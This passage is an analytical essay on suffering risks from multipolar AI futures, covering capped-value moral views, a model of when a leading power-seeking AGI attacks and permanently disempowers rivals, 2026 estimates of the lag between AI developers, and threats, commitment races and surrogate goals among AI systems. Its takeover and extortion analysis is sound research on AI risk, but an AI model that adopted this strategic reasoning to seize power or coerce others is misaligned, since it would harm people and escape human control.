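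The cap has to apply to the difference our own civilisation makes. If it applies to the whole universe, and aliens are common, then anything we add is tiny next to what already exists. Even a curve that levels off is nearly straight over such a small change, so the cap has almost no effect. But capping our own contribution also has problems, the worst of which is how it treats suffering.

One method caps the happiness and the suffering separately and then subtracts. Another subtracts first and caps the result. To see the difference, take an invented rule that turns a total of x into 100 × x/(1 + x), which never exceeds 100. Compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a smaller one that has 5 units of good and no bad:

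- Capping separately gives about 91 − 50 = 41 for the first future and 83 for the second.
- Subtracting first leaves 9 units in the first future, which gives 90, against 83 for the second.

If good and bad are capped separately, even a trace of suffering greatly reduces a future's value. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, a civilisation across every reachable star would lose more than half its possible value if it contained a single star system's worth of bad. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying a cap avoids this, but has another strange result. If a million galaxies of good exactly cancelled a million galaxies of bad, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would change the total from worthless to mostly great.

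A limit on how bad things can get is harder to defend. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a future in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain, and a technology that would either end that future painlessly or make it ten times as large. If ten times the size is ten times as bad, using the technology makes sense only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. At exactly 90%, the expected badness is the same as not using it (10 × 0.1 = 1). (The published text gives the condition as a chance below 10%, apparently with the two probabilities swapped.) If badness had a limit and the original future were already near it, a much smaller chance of a painless end would justify using the technology, which seems wrong.

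Suppose that value has a cap and badness has none. About 10²² star systems are within reach, and a common-sense utopia around just one of them already comes close to the cap. A hell that used every star would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good, so any probability of such a hell above one in 10²² would make survival worse than extinction in expectation. S-risks then dominate the calculation, but this result comes almost entirely from the cap, not from evidence about AI.

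### Averaging over moral views

Many people are unsure which of these views is right. If they average the values a future has on each view, the sign of the result can depend on which unit is assumed to matter equally on both. The earlier future has H = 100 and S = 5, and we can give equal credence to k = 1 and k = 100. If a unit of happiness matters equally on both views, the future's values are 95 and −400, and the average is −152.5. If a unit of suffering matters equally instead, the second value becomes 100/100 − 5 = −4, and the average is 45.5.

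Moorhouse and MacAskill found the same problem in a choice between two options. The cautious option offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. They split their credence evenly between a view that doesn't cap value, a view that limits it in both directions, and a view that caps it but values the worst feasible future at −10,000. One method scales the views so that they all give the same value to the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, which makes the ambitious option far worse than extinction. Another matches the views pair by pair on outcomes they seem to agree about, which makes the ambitious option much better than the cautious one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the first method is implausible,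 because discovering more galaxies would reduce the uncapped view's influence, but they draw no firm conclusion.

DiGiovanni suggests looking for actions that are good under most moral views. Severe suffering is bad under nearly all of them, but they differ on what is good, which favours work on s-risks. Others reply that the safest course is to keep humanity alive so that it can work out the right view later. DiGiovanni answers that human values also tend to no longer determine what happens in futures with s-risks, so nobody could act on what they had worked out.

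### Whether suffering costs as much to produce as happiness

The moral view fixes k, but H and S are matters of fact. In a future full of computers, they depend on how much happiness or suffering a given amount of energy can produce. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) imagines hardware that produces as much pleasure ("hedonium") or pain ("dolorium") as possible per unit of energy. If a civilisation that had settled the galaxy devoted a sizeable share of its resources to either, all life on Earth would account for a negligible part of the total happiness and suffering.

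Shulman assumes by default that pleasure and pain are equally efficient. Both need some connection to awareness, memory and decisions, so they should place similar demands on the hardware. Pain looms larger in animals for reasons of survival and reproduction, which an engineer could ignore. A commenter objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, which suggests that pleasure is harder to produce and maintain. Shulman answered that pain evolved as a response to damage because that was useful, and that artificial minds needn't have the same link.

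This argument rests on the lack of any known reason for a difference, since nobody has built either kind of hardware. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions one possible reason. On some Epicurean accounts, the complete absence of pain is already the limit of pleasure, so there would be nothing for hedonium to maximise. Knutsson adds that Shulman's comparison leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware, which could be lower for pain. The comparison also covers only totals. Even if pain and pleasure gave the same total per unit of energy, pain could reach much greater intensities, which would matter a great deal to anyone who gives priority to extreme suffering.

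The value of such a future can be written as

V = R(ax − kby)

where R is the total of resources, x and y are the shares that go into producing happiness and suffering, and a and b are the amounts that each unit of resources yields. To take invented figures, let 1% of resources go to hedonium and 0.1% to dolorium. With equal yields, the future is net-negative for anyone whose k is above 10. If pain is twice as easy to produce, the dividing line drops to 5, and a person with k = 8 has to change sides.

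There are reasons to expect x to be larger than y. Forethought expects some future actors to try to produce as much good as possible, and far fewer, but still some, to try to produce as much bad as possible. DiGiovanni likewise grants that most intelligent agents have little reason to want suffering for its own sake. But x and y may rise together because, as a commenter on Shulman's post noted, others could threaten a faction that wants hedonium with dolorium. The same commenter expected evolution among space-settling cultures to select against devoting many resources to either. In that case the balance would depend on ordinary working minds, whose suffering would be a by-product, and we could infer little about them from Shulman's symmetry.

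### How value may be spread across futures

Forethought's recent *Better Futures* series calculates the future's expected value by multiplying the probability that we avoid a near-worthless future ("Surviving") by the expected value of the future if we do ("Flourishing"). If the chance of surviving is 80% and the surviving futures are 10% as good as they could be, making survival certain adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, while making those futures perfect adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

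This calculation works only if Flourishing is positive, which Forethought explicitly assumes. If Flourishing were −0.1, making survival certain would lower the expected value from −0.08 to −0.1.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect Flourishing to be low because one serious flaw, such as the mistreatment of digital minds, could ruin an otherwise very good future. To illustrate this, they model a future's value as the product of several independent factors, each drawn at random from between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, and even a future in the top quarter may be worth as little as 0.034. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises this model for excluding futures of negative value, which are not hard to imagine.

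The criticism is fair, and the gap matters because letting just one of the five factors range from −1 to 1 makes half of all futures net-negative and brings the expected value to zero. Letting all the factors go below zero would not work, because two terrible flaws would then multiply into a positive value. To include s-risks, a model would need to subtract the suffering as a separate term, as H − kS does.

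MacAskill says the series is mostly about making good futures better. He accepts that s-risks could be the top priority on some values, but suspects that work on the upside generally matters more. His reasons are the moderate k of 4 to 10, his expectation that people will miss chances to do good more often than they create bad things, and the difficulty of finding anything useful to do about s-risks. The last reason affects how to spend effort but not the size of the expected loss. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, warns against inferring that the expected value of the future is barely above zero, since people may aim for a narrow target and hit it, as aircraft designers did. It also discusses threats as a problem for trade between groups with different values.

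*Beyond Existential Risk* deals more directly with futures worth less than zero. It challenges Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Forethought argues that focusing exclusively on existential risk makes sense only if nearly all likely futures are either very good or almost worthless, and if nothing we do could produce one in between. In one of its examples, a strong world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes every later period 5% worse. If the good future is worth 100, this lowers the expected value from 99 to 95.

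Forethought considers several reasons why futures might divide so sharply. Civilisations that pass some moral threshold might all drift towards the best outcome, but an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. A low cap on value might put most surviving futures near that cap, but this fails if badness has no similar limit. Finally, the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that the rest are nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought is agnostic about this last claim. The precise version of the claim compares only uses with positive value, so it has no bearing on how bad the worst uses are.

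Net-negative futures therefore appear in the paper mainly as counterexamples to the sharp division, and Forethought doesn't estimate how likely they are. The paper's most relevant point for a multipolar world is that different groups may divide up space and use their shares differently. Suppose 99% of the reachable stars go to groups that produce good things and 1% to groups that produce equally intense bad things. With no caps and k = 1, that future is worth 98% of the best possible. If value has a low cap and badness has none, the 10²⁰ star systems of suffering in that 1% make the future far worse than an empty one.

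## How to judge whether the future will be multipolar

The number of companies that build AI is a poor guide to how many powers there will be. A world can contain a vast number of AI systems and still have one power that overrules all the others.

### Four meanings of "many AI systems"

The phrase can mean at least four things:

- Many developers: several companies build their own models.
- Many copies: one model runs on thousands of machines at once.
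- Many directors: several states or firms use AI for their own ends, whoever built it.
- Many goals: several AI agents have different final goals, meaning goals they pursue for their own sake.

Drescher's argument applies only if there are powers that want incompatible things and can't overrule each other. These powers can be states or firms that direct AI, or agents with different final goals. Developers aren't necessarily such powers, because one government may be able to overrule every developer in its territory. Copies of an AI that share a final goal about the world become rivals only if different owners direct them, or if each copy cares more about its own survival than that of the others.

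Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones. Counting companies can overstate the number of powers, because the Chinese companies count as one power here if Beijing can overrule them all. It can also understate the number, because a single developer can equip many powers. Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models (the numbers that training produces), so anyone with enough computers can run those models. Today's count is also weak evidence about who will hold power in the future, because the systems that might decide this have not been built yet.

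### A model of attack, defence and lag

Five factors seem to matter most: how fast AI progresses, how far followers lag behind the leader, whether attack is easier than defence, whether a leading AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy it, and whether rivals can merge by binding agreement. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, builds a model around lag, attack and defence. The model concerns AGIs, defined as artificial general intelligences that plan strategically and seek power.

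An attack, in their sense, permanently disempowers any rival that hasn't yet put up a defence. Each AGI first goes through a "takeoff", which ends when it is acting autonomously and is able to plan an attack or a defence. The model has four lengths of time:

- TT is the takeoff time, which is the same for every AGI.
- AT is the time needed to plan and carry out an attack after takeoff.
- DT is the time needed to plan and put up a defence after takeoff.
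- LT is the lag between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.

If we start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins, the leader can attack at TT + AT at the earliest. The follower starts later by LT, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader's attack succeeds if it comes first. TT appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

AT < LT + DT.

If the follower attacks instead, it can do so at LT + TT + AT, and the leader's defence is ready at TT + DT. The follower's attack therefore succeeds only if

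LT + AT < DT.

The lag helps the leader in both cases. A follower can win only if defence takes longer than attack by more than the lag.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 10 days, and the follower lags the leader by 180 days. The leader can attack 30 days after its takeoff ends, but the follower's defence isn't ready until day 180 + 10 = 190, so the leader wins easily even though attacking takes three times as long as defending. The follower can't attack until day 180 + 30 = 210, when the leader's defence has been ready for 200 days. If the lag is only 14 days, the follower's defence is ready on day 24, six days before the leader can attack, and the world stays multipolar.

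### From times to probabilities

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to turn beliefs about them into a probability. The simpler one is to consider which of the three times is longest. The leader is certain to win if the attack time is shorter than the lag or the defence time. In their example, someone expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, and gives a 92% probability that the attack time isn't the longest. For this person, the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92%, because the leader can also win when the attack time is the longest, as long as it is shorter than the other two combined.

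The other method treats the lag time (LT), attack time (AT) and defence time (DT) as normally distributed. In one example, their means are 15, 30 and 3, and their standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1. LT + DT − AT then has a mean of 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 9) ≈ 4.4. The outcome is unipolar only if this quantity is positive, which has a probability of about 0.3%.

That figure depends heavily on the small standard deviations. Tripling those of the lag and the attack time to 9, while keeping the same means, raises the probability to about 17%. Anyone who uses this method should give wide ranges, because the technology doesn't exist yet and its timing is uncertain.

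Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on cybersecurity research to argue provisionally that attack will be quicker than defence. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, in which case the attack will succeed. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws is in a much better position. The advantage may therefore shift from attack to defence as both sides devote more resources to finding flaws, and very capable AI systems could devote a great deal.

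### The decision to attack

In the simplest version of the model, the leader always attacks. A later version lets each AGI compare its options by expected utility, which is expected value by the AGI's own preferences. If p is the leader's estimate of its chance of victory, it attacks when

p × u(victory) + (1 − p) × u(failure) > u(no attack).

If the leader values victory at 100, no attack at 60 and a failed attack at 50 (invented numbers), it attacks when p, the chance that an attack succeeds, is above 20%. If retaliation or lost trade lowers the value of a failed attack to 0, the leader attacks only when p is above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that we should nearly always expect an attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

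Attacking is also less attractive to an AGI that doesn't know whether it is the leader, because it has to consider that a rival may strike first and so has more reason to build a defence. Having many rivals makes attacking less attractive too, because the AGI has to beat all of them to become the only power. If it had a 90% chance against each of ten rivals, and the contests were independent, its chance of beating them all would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real contests might not be independent, because ten systems running similar software could share the same flaw.

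### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is bargaining. Wars are costly, so two rational enemies should usually prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply, following the political scientist James Fearon, that bargaining can fail when each side has private information and a reason to lie about it, or when neither can trust the other to keep a deal. They think both conditions would hold here. A follower gains nothing from making concessions if the leader can take them and attack anyway, especially if the leader's chance of winning grows with time.

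This reply is weaker if AI systems can make promises they cannot break. Two states might, for instance, jointly build an AI whose overriding task is to enforce their treaty. If that AI can overrule both states, the world has become unipolar, governed by an AI that pursues a compromise between their goals. A forecaster who expects rivals to strike binding deals therefore has to say who could overrule whom afterwards.

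The model's advice on secrecy also depends on whether the AGIs can bargain. If they can't, uncertainty about who is ahead makes attacks less likely, so more secrecy could help the world stay multipolar. But political scientists often hold that good information prevents wars by making a settlement easier to find, so secrecy could have the opposite effect if deals are possible.

The model also reduces the contest to one exchange, which either destroys the follower or leaves it safe. It doesn't cover a fight between AGIs and humans, for which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think conventional models of war are more suitable. It also leaves out the possibility that governments might seize a leading developer, or detect and disable a dangerous system before it could attack.

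### How close the race was in late 2026

The lag is the only quantity in the model that we have even a rough measurement of. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from March 2023. After that, 17 other models held first place up to June 2026, each for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, so some of these changes are within the margin of error.

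The leading model can change without the leading developer changing. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for 98, so the company led for 194 days in a row. Five of the six longest leads in Epoch's record belong to OpenAI. The rapid turnover shows that no company has pulled far ahead in released models, but seven weeks underestimates the gap between companies.

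A power without its own leading AI developer could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the gap between these and the best closed models indicates how far behind the frontier it would be. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They counted an open model as having caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. When they required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

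Edwards and Emberson think their estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private, and leading companies don't always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, and found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Part of the gap on private benchmarks may not be real, because testers often run open models through outside providers whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores.

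The rivalry between the United States and China is closer to what the argument requires, since neither state can overrule the other. In an older comparison by Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 on, with a range of 4 to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the lag at about six and a half months by December 2026, even though the United States had roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November, warned that the lag could grow to nine months because of tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and better defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another.

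Other reports make the race look much closer. ChinaTechNews, in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3%. These small percentages needn't contradict a lag of half a year. On Epoch's index, the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points, about 5% of a leading score near 160. But 8 points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The model of attack and defence uses time, so a forecaster should look for a lag in months and ignore the percentages.

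El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had backed some form of slowdown after a series of incidents with their systems, but that neither Washington nor Beijing appeared willing to follow. Their apparent reluctance makes an early merger by agreement less likely, though governments may change their minds.

These figures suggest a lag of perhaps two to six months between leading American companies and six to nine months between the two countries. Whether these lags are short enough to keep the world multipolar depends on the other times in the model. With a six-month lag, the world stays multipolar only if an attack takes at least six months longer to prepare than a defence.

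### Whether self-improvement could open a decisive gap

The lag could also matter more later, if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss Bostrom's example of a project that takes twelve months to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. The project takes nine months to reach the "crossover", after which the system's own work drives most of its progress, and only three more to reach superintelligence. If the leader is six months ahead, the follower is only at its own month 6 when the leader reaches superintelligence, still three months short of the crossover. A constant six-month lag has by then produced an enormous difference in capability.

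If the same process took ten years, with the crossover after seven and a half years, a follower six months behind would be two years past its own crossover when the leader finished. Even a long lag does the follower little harm if progress is slow enough. With steady exponential growth, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower, where L is the lag and d is the capability doubling time. As an invented example, a six-month lag makes the leader 2.8 times as capable if d is four months, and 64 times if d is one month.

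The simple attack-defence-lag model can't represent this, because takeoff time cancels out and a completed defence stops any attacker, however capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of the takeoff would matter again if the outcome depended on relative capability. That dependence seems more realistic, since a defence that stops an equally capable attacker may not stop one 64 times as capable.

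However, followers have so far kept up by copying the leader's progress through published research, distillation and downloaded weights. This helps to explain how Chinese companies stay within months of the frontier with so much less computing power. A leader can prevent much of this copying by keeping its best system private. If it also uses that system for research, its lead in computing power would matter more, because more chips would let it run more AI researchers at once. A short lag between released models is therefore only weak evidence against a sudden gap.

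### How long a multipolar period could last

Some people who accept that several powers may emerge expect the period to be short, because superintelligent systems would soon merge or fight until one won. A common reply is that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees, yet human civilisation has remained multipolar. The comparison shows that high intelligence doesn't by itself produce a single ruler. But no human is vastly more intelligent than all the others or can copy themselves by buying more computers, so it gives little evidence that AI systems of very different abilities would remain multipolar.

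Even a small annual risk that one power takes over adds up over time. At 1% a year, a multipolar world would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. For it to last millions of years, the annual risk would have to keep falling. This could happen if defences improve until nobody can break them, or if powers spread to distant stars, where conquest is slow and hard to coordinate.

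Unipolar worlds can also become multipolar. If a is the annual chance that a multipolar world becomes unipolar and b is the annual chance of the reverse, then in the long run the world is multipolar for a fraction b/(a + b) of the time. With a at 1% and b at 0.1%, that fraction is about 9%. A forecaster who thinks a dominant power would be nearly impossible to remove should expect the distant future to be mostly unipolar, even if the next century is not.

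A short multipolar period could still matter a great deal. Within a few years, rivals might carry out terrible threats or sign an agreement that settles how everyone uses the stars. The period's length matters more for slow processes such as evolutionary competition.

### How to state the estimate

A usable estimate gives the probability of each type of world at a specific date and the probability that this type will last until a later date. It also has to separate worlds with transformative AI from worlds without it. Today's world is already multipolar, so someone who expects no transformative AI before 2050 can put the chance of multipolarity at 95% without expecting any of the dangers in Drescher's comment.

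The 92% in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example is also conditional on at least one power-seeking AGI existing, so it isn't the overall chance of a unipolar future. If the chance of such an AGI by the chosen date is 50%, the 92% contributes only 0.50 × 0.92 = 46% to that overall chance.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2050. The chance that the world is unipolar at that date is 70% if transformative AI has arrived and 5% if it hasn't. For simplicity, the example assumes that civilisation survives either way.

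| World at the end of 2050 | Probability | Chance that the type then lasts until 2150 | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar, with transformative AI | 0.50 × 0.30 = 15% | 40% | 6% |
| Unipolar, with transformative AI | 0.50 × 0.70 = 35% | 80% | 28% |
| Multipolar, without it | 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5% | 20% | 9.5% |
| Unipolar, without it | 0.50 × 0.05 = 2.5% | 20% | 0.5% |

This forecaster gives a 62.5% chance to a multipolar world in 2050, but only 15% to a multipolar world with transformative AI and 6% to one that lasts for the following century. The 15% is the better starting point for someone worried about threats between AI systems, since a few years of rivalry might be enough, while the 6% is better for someone worried about slow competition. Either figure can be split between Bova's two cases, rivalry among humans who direct AI systems and rivalry among the systems themselves.

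## How conflict and threats between AI systems could cause suffering

Rational rivals may fight even when a settlement would leave both better off. In his 1995 account of war, Fearon attributes this to private information, the lack of any way to guarantee a deal, and prizes that the rivals cannot divide. DiGiovanni argues that the same causes would apply to superhuman AI systems insofar as they behave like the rational actors of game theory.

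### Why two rational rivals might fight

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, compete for resources worth 100 units, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever won (these numbers are invented). Each accepts any share at least as large as its expected gain from fighting. If both believe A would win 60% of the time, A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a fight and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Both would then do at least as well as by fighting if they agreed to any split that gives A between 50 and 70 units and B the rest.

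Now suppose each believes that it would win 65% of the time. Each demands at least 65 − 10 = 55 units, for a total of 110, so no division of the 100 available units satisfies both. A deal is possible here only if the two estimates add up to no more than 120%, because avoiding a fight saves only 20 units. The rivals could compare their evidence, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, and revealing a real weapon may show the other side how to counter it. AI systems may be especially prone to such disagreements, since their abilities are hard to measure and nobody has yet seen a war between them.

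A deal can also fail when both sides agree on all the facts. Suppose A's chance of winning is 60% today but will be 90% next year, when A will have more computers. Next year A will accept no less than 90 − 10 = 80 units, which leaves B with 20 at most. B can expect 30 from fighting now. A would willingly promise B 35 units forever, but if nothing holds A to the promise, B has reason to attack now. Fast progress makes this problem worse because the balance of power can shift further before anyone has built an institution to enforce promises.

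The third cause, a prize that can't be divided, is probably the least important. If only one side can have the prize, B gets nothing by giving way and 30 by fighting. They could instead draw lots with a 60% chance for A, which is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, 10 more than each would get from a fight. But the loser would have to honour the result, so the obstacle is again the lack of a binding promise.

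### How a threat can pay

A threat can arise without a dispute over resources. One side says it will do something harmful, which it would otherwise have no interest in doing, unless the other side meets its demands. The threat is executed if the first side does the harm because the other side refused.

Let the demand be worth 30 units to the threatener, and let carrying out the threat cost it 5. If the target refuses with probability q, and the threatener always carries out its threat after a refusal, threatening pays when

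30(1 − q) − 5q > 0,

which means when q is below 30/35, or about 86%. A threatener could meet refusal five times out of six and still come out slightly ahead.

Suppose the threatened harm is as bad for the target as losing 200 units. Giving in then means a smaller expected loss whenever the target thinks the threat has more than a 15% chance of being real, since 0.15 × 200 = 30. But giving in once may attract more demands, so the target could have good reason to refuse. If it refuses half the time, the threatener expects to gain 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 units, and the target expects to lose 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 200 = 115. The harm occurs in half of all cases, although both sides would have preferred almost any other outcome.

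If the target refuses, the threatener would be 5 units better off doing nothing than carrying out the threat, so the target has reason to suspect a bluff unless the threatener has a reputation to protect or has bound itself in advance to follow through. Binding commitments would have let A keep its promise to B in the earlier example, but they would also make threats more believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about which commitments people should allow AI agents to make, since an agent can use them to coerce others or to protect itself from coercion.

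The danger may also grow with the number of powers, since two powers form only one pair but ten form 45. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of a threat being carried out, the chance of at least one among ten powers would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or about 36%. But with more than two powers, some could join forces to punish any that practises extortion.

### Commitment races

Threatening a target is pointless if it has visibly bound itself to refuse every threat, but refusing is very harmful to the target if the threatener has visibly bound itself to carry out its threats. Each side therefore wants to commit before the other does, which creates a commitment race.

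The game of Chicken illustrates the stakes of conflict. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which a driver who dares gets 5 if the other swerves, and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both dare, they get −9 each. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window first, in full view of the other, gets 5, because the other then does better by swerving. If both throw it out at the same moment, they crash and get −9 each.

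Racing to commit first leaves each system less time to find out what the other has already done. Greater intelligence may not help much, because a system that studies its rival carefully before committing risks letting the rival commit first. Both could adopt conditional policies, such as yielding to any fair demand, but these policies are compatible only if both systems use the same idea of fairness.

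### Where the suffering comes in

Ordinary fighting can harm bystanders and whoever does the fighting, as human wars do. A threat creates suffering in a more direct way, because the threatener chooses the harm for its effect on the target. DiGiovanni notes that AI systems which fail to reach a compromise might create something terrible as a tactic even if none of them wants it for its own sake. For that to become an s-risk in the absolute sense, with far more suffering than in Earth's history, several things have to be true together:

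- The target cares about the suffering of others, or acts for someone who does.
- The threatener has enough resources to cause suffering on an astronomical scale.
- The target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat at full scale.
- The victims can feel. On that scale they would probably be digital minds.

The second condition makes the timing of the conflict important. In the example, carrying out the threat uses 5 of the 100 units at stake. If those 100 units stood for all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach, the threatener would use the resources of 5 × 10²⁰ star systems to cause harm. Two companies' AI systems that threaten each other on Earth have far fewer resources. They could still cause an s-risk if their conflict decides who controls space afterwards, or if they bind their successors to carry out a threat later.

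A threatener has no reason to prepare more harm than it needs to move the target. If the target already counts a small amount of suffering as the worst thing possible, nobody has a reason to threaten more than that. Stuart Armstrong has proposed building something like this into AI systems, so that they rate all outcomes below a certain level as equally bad. Such a cap on badness would serve as a practical defence against blackmail, even though it seemed hard to justify as a moral view. However, the AI would also stop caring whether a disaster got worse once it reached that level.

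### Whether anyone can blackmail an AI with suffering

Many of the AI systems that people fear would not care about suffering. The standard example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Nobody could extort anything from it by threatening to torture simulated people. A rival would instead threaten to destroy paperclips, and carrying out that threat would cause waste but no suffering.

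This objection rules out a large class of conflicts. If no power in a multipolar world cares about suffering, threats are no reason to expect an s-risk. But only the target of a threat has to care about suffering, so a paperclip maximiser could threaten to cause it in order to get resources for paperclips from an AI with humane goals.

Two kinds of AI are vulnerable to threats that involve suffering. The first acts on behalf of humans, like the system in Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which controls valuable resources and infers human preferences. A rival with enough power could threaten to violate those preferences as badly as it can, for instance by killing people. The second has its own goals, which ended up close to human values but not quite right. It cares about minds in general, so a rival could threaten to make them suffer.

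Given this objection, multipolar worlds look dangerous when they mix AI systems that are indifferent to suffering with ones that care about it, because they then contain both threateners and targets. A world of wholly indifferent systems may be worthless, but it lacks targets for such threats. Making each AI loyal to its owner does not remove the danger because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, loyal agents can still come into conflict when their owners want different things. To estimate this risk, the forecaster who estimated a 15% chance of a multipolar world with transformative AI would have to multiply that figure by the chance that at least one power cares about suffering and another is willing to exploit that concern.

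### Whether rational AI systems would find a way out

A second objection is that highly intelligent systems would see that conflict is wasteful and find a way to avoid it. They might have better tools for this than humans do. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems could search through more possible settlements, monitor agreements and act as mediators. They might also inspect each other's code, which would reduce private information and make promises more credible, though most work on this is still theoretical.

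Similar systems have a further reason to hold back. An AI facing a rival built from the same model may reason that the rival will probably make the same choice it does, whether that is aggression or restraint. Some decision theorists endorse this reasoning, called superrationality or evidential reasoning, and others reject it. It does little to prevent conflict between rivals that differ greatly in design or strength.

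Even when two AI systems know that good settlements exist, they can disagree about which one to choose. In the earlier case, A and B agree that A would win 60% of the time. A can argue that shares should reflect strength, which gives A 60 of the 100 units available. B can argue for equal shares, which gives each of them 50. Neither division would leave either system worse off than fighting. But if A has bound itself to accept no less than 60 and B no less than 50, their demands add up to 110, so they fight, and A can expect 50 units and B 30. Economists have proposed several rules for dividing the gains from cooperation, and two perfectly rational negotiators can each favour the rule that gives them more.

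The AI systems could negotiate about which rule to use, but the same disagreement would then arise over how to choose it. Both sides would find a rule easier to accept if they adopted it before they knew who would be stronger, which is one reason to work on the problem early. AI systems might also be able to avoid a fight but have no motive to do so. If they don't regard the damage as a loss, there is no puzzle about why they would fight, however much the rest of us lose.

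So intelligence is a reason to expect AI systems to fight over a smaller share of their disputes than humans do, though they could still fight over some. The size of the reduction is a guess. Someone who thinks transparent code will solve most bargaining problems might put the chance of a disastrous failure at a tenth of someone else's estimate, and no existing evidence would show who is right.

### Surrogate goals

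One proposal is to make threats harmless if they occur. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann named and published it in 2017, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that somebody gives an agent so that others will threaten this goal instead of what really matters. In Baumann's example, Alice cares about money and even more about staying alive, so Bob could demand money by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a harmless sphere rather than killing her.

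Adding a surrogate goal to the earlier example changes only one line of the calculation, provided that the target responds to a threat against that goal as it would to the original threat, and that both threats require the same resources from the threatener.

| | Ordinary threat | Threat against a surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target refuses | 50% | 50% |
| Threatener's cost of carrying out the threat | 5 | 5 |
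| Threatener's expected gain | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Harm from an executed threat, by the target's original values | 200 | 0 |
| Target's expected loss, by its original values | 115 | 15 |

With a surrogate goal, the target still gives in half the time, so it still loses 15 units on average. Extortion remains as profitable as before, and a ruthless power can still grow richer by it. But the surrogate goal removes the 100 units of expected harm from the executed threat, which is the part that could amount to an s-risk.

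#### The conditions it has to meet

Baumann describes several conditions for a surrogate goal to work. It mustn't interfere with anything else the agent does, so it should concern something that almost never comes up. The goal could also stay dormant until someone makes a threat, but then the agent needs a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade, which is hard.

The surrogate must also be separate enough from the original goal that a single act can't threaten both. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could threaten both goals by threatening her life. Even if the goals were unrelated, he might threaten both to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate with no upper limit, such as an aversion that grows with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening to make a larger sphere.

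The threatener has to believe that the surrogate goal is real and find the surrogate threat about as attractive as the ordinary one. If surrogate threats were much less attractive, the threatener would have a reason to punish the agent for adopting the goal, and would aim the punishment at what the agent originally cared about. If they were much more attractive, they would encourage extortion.

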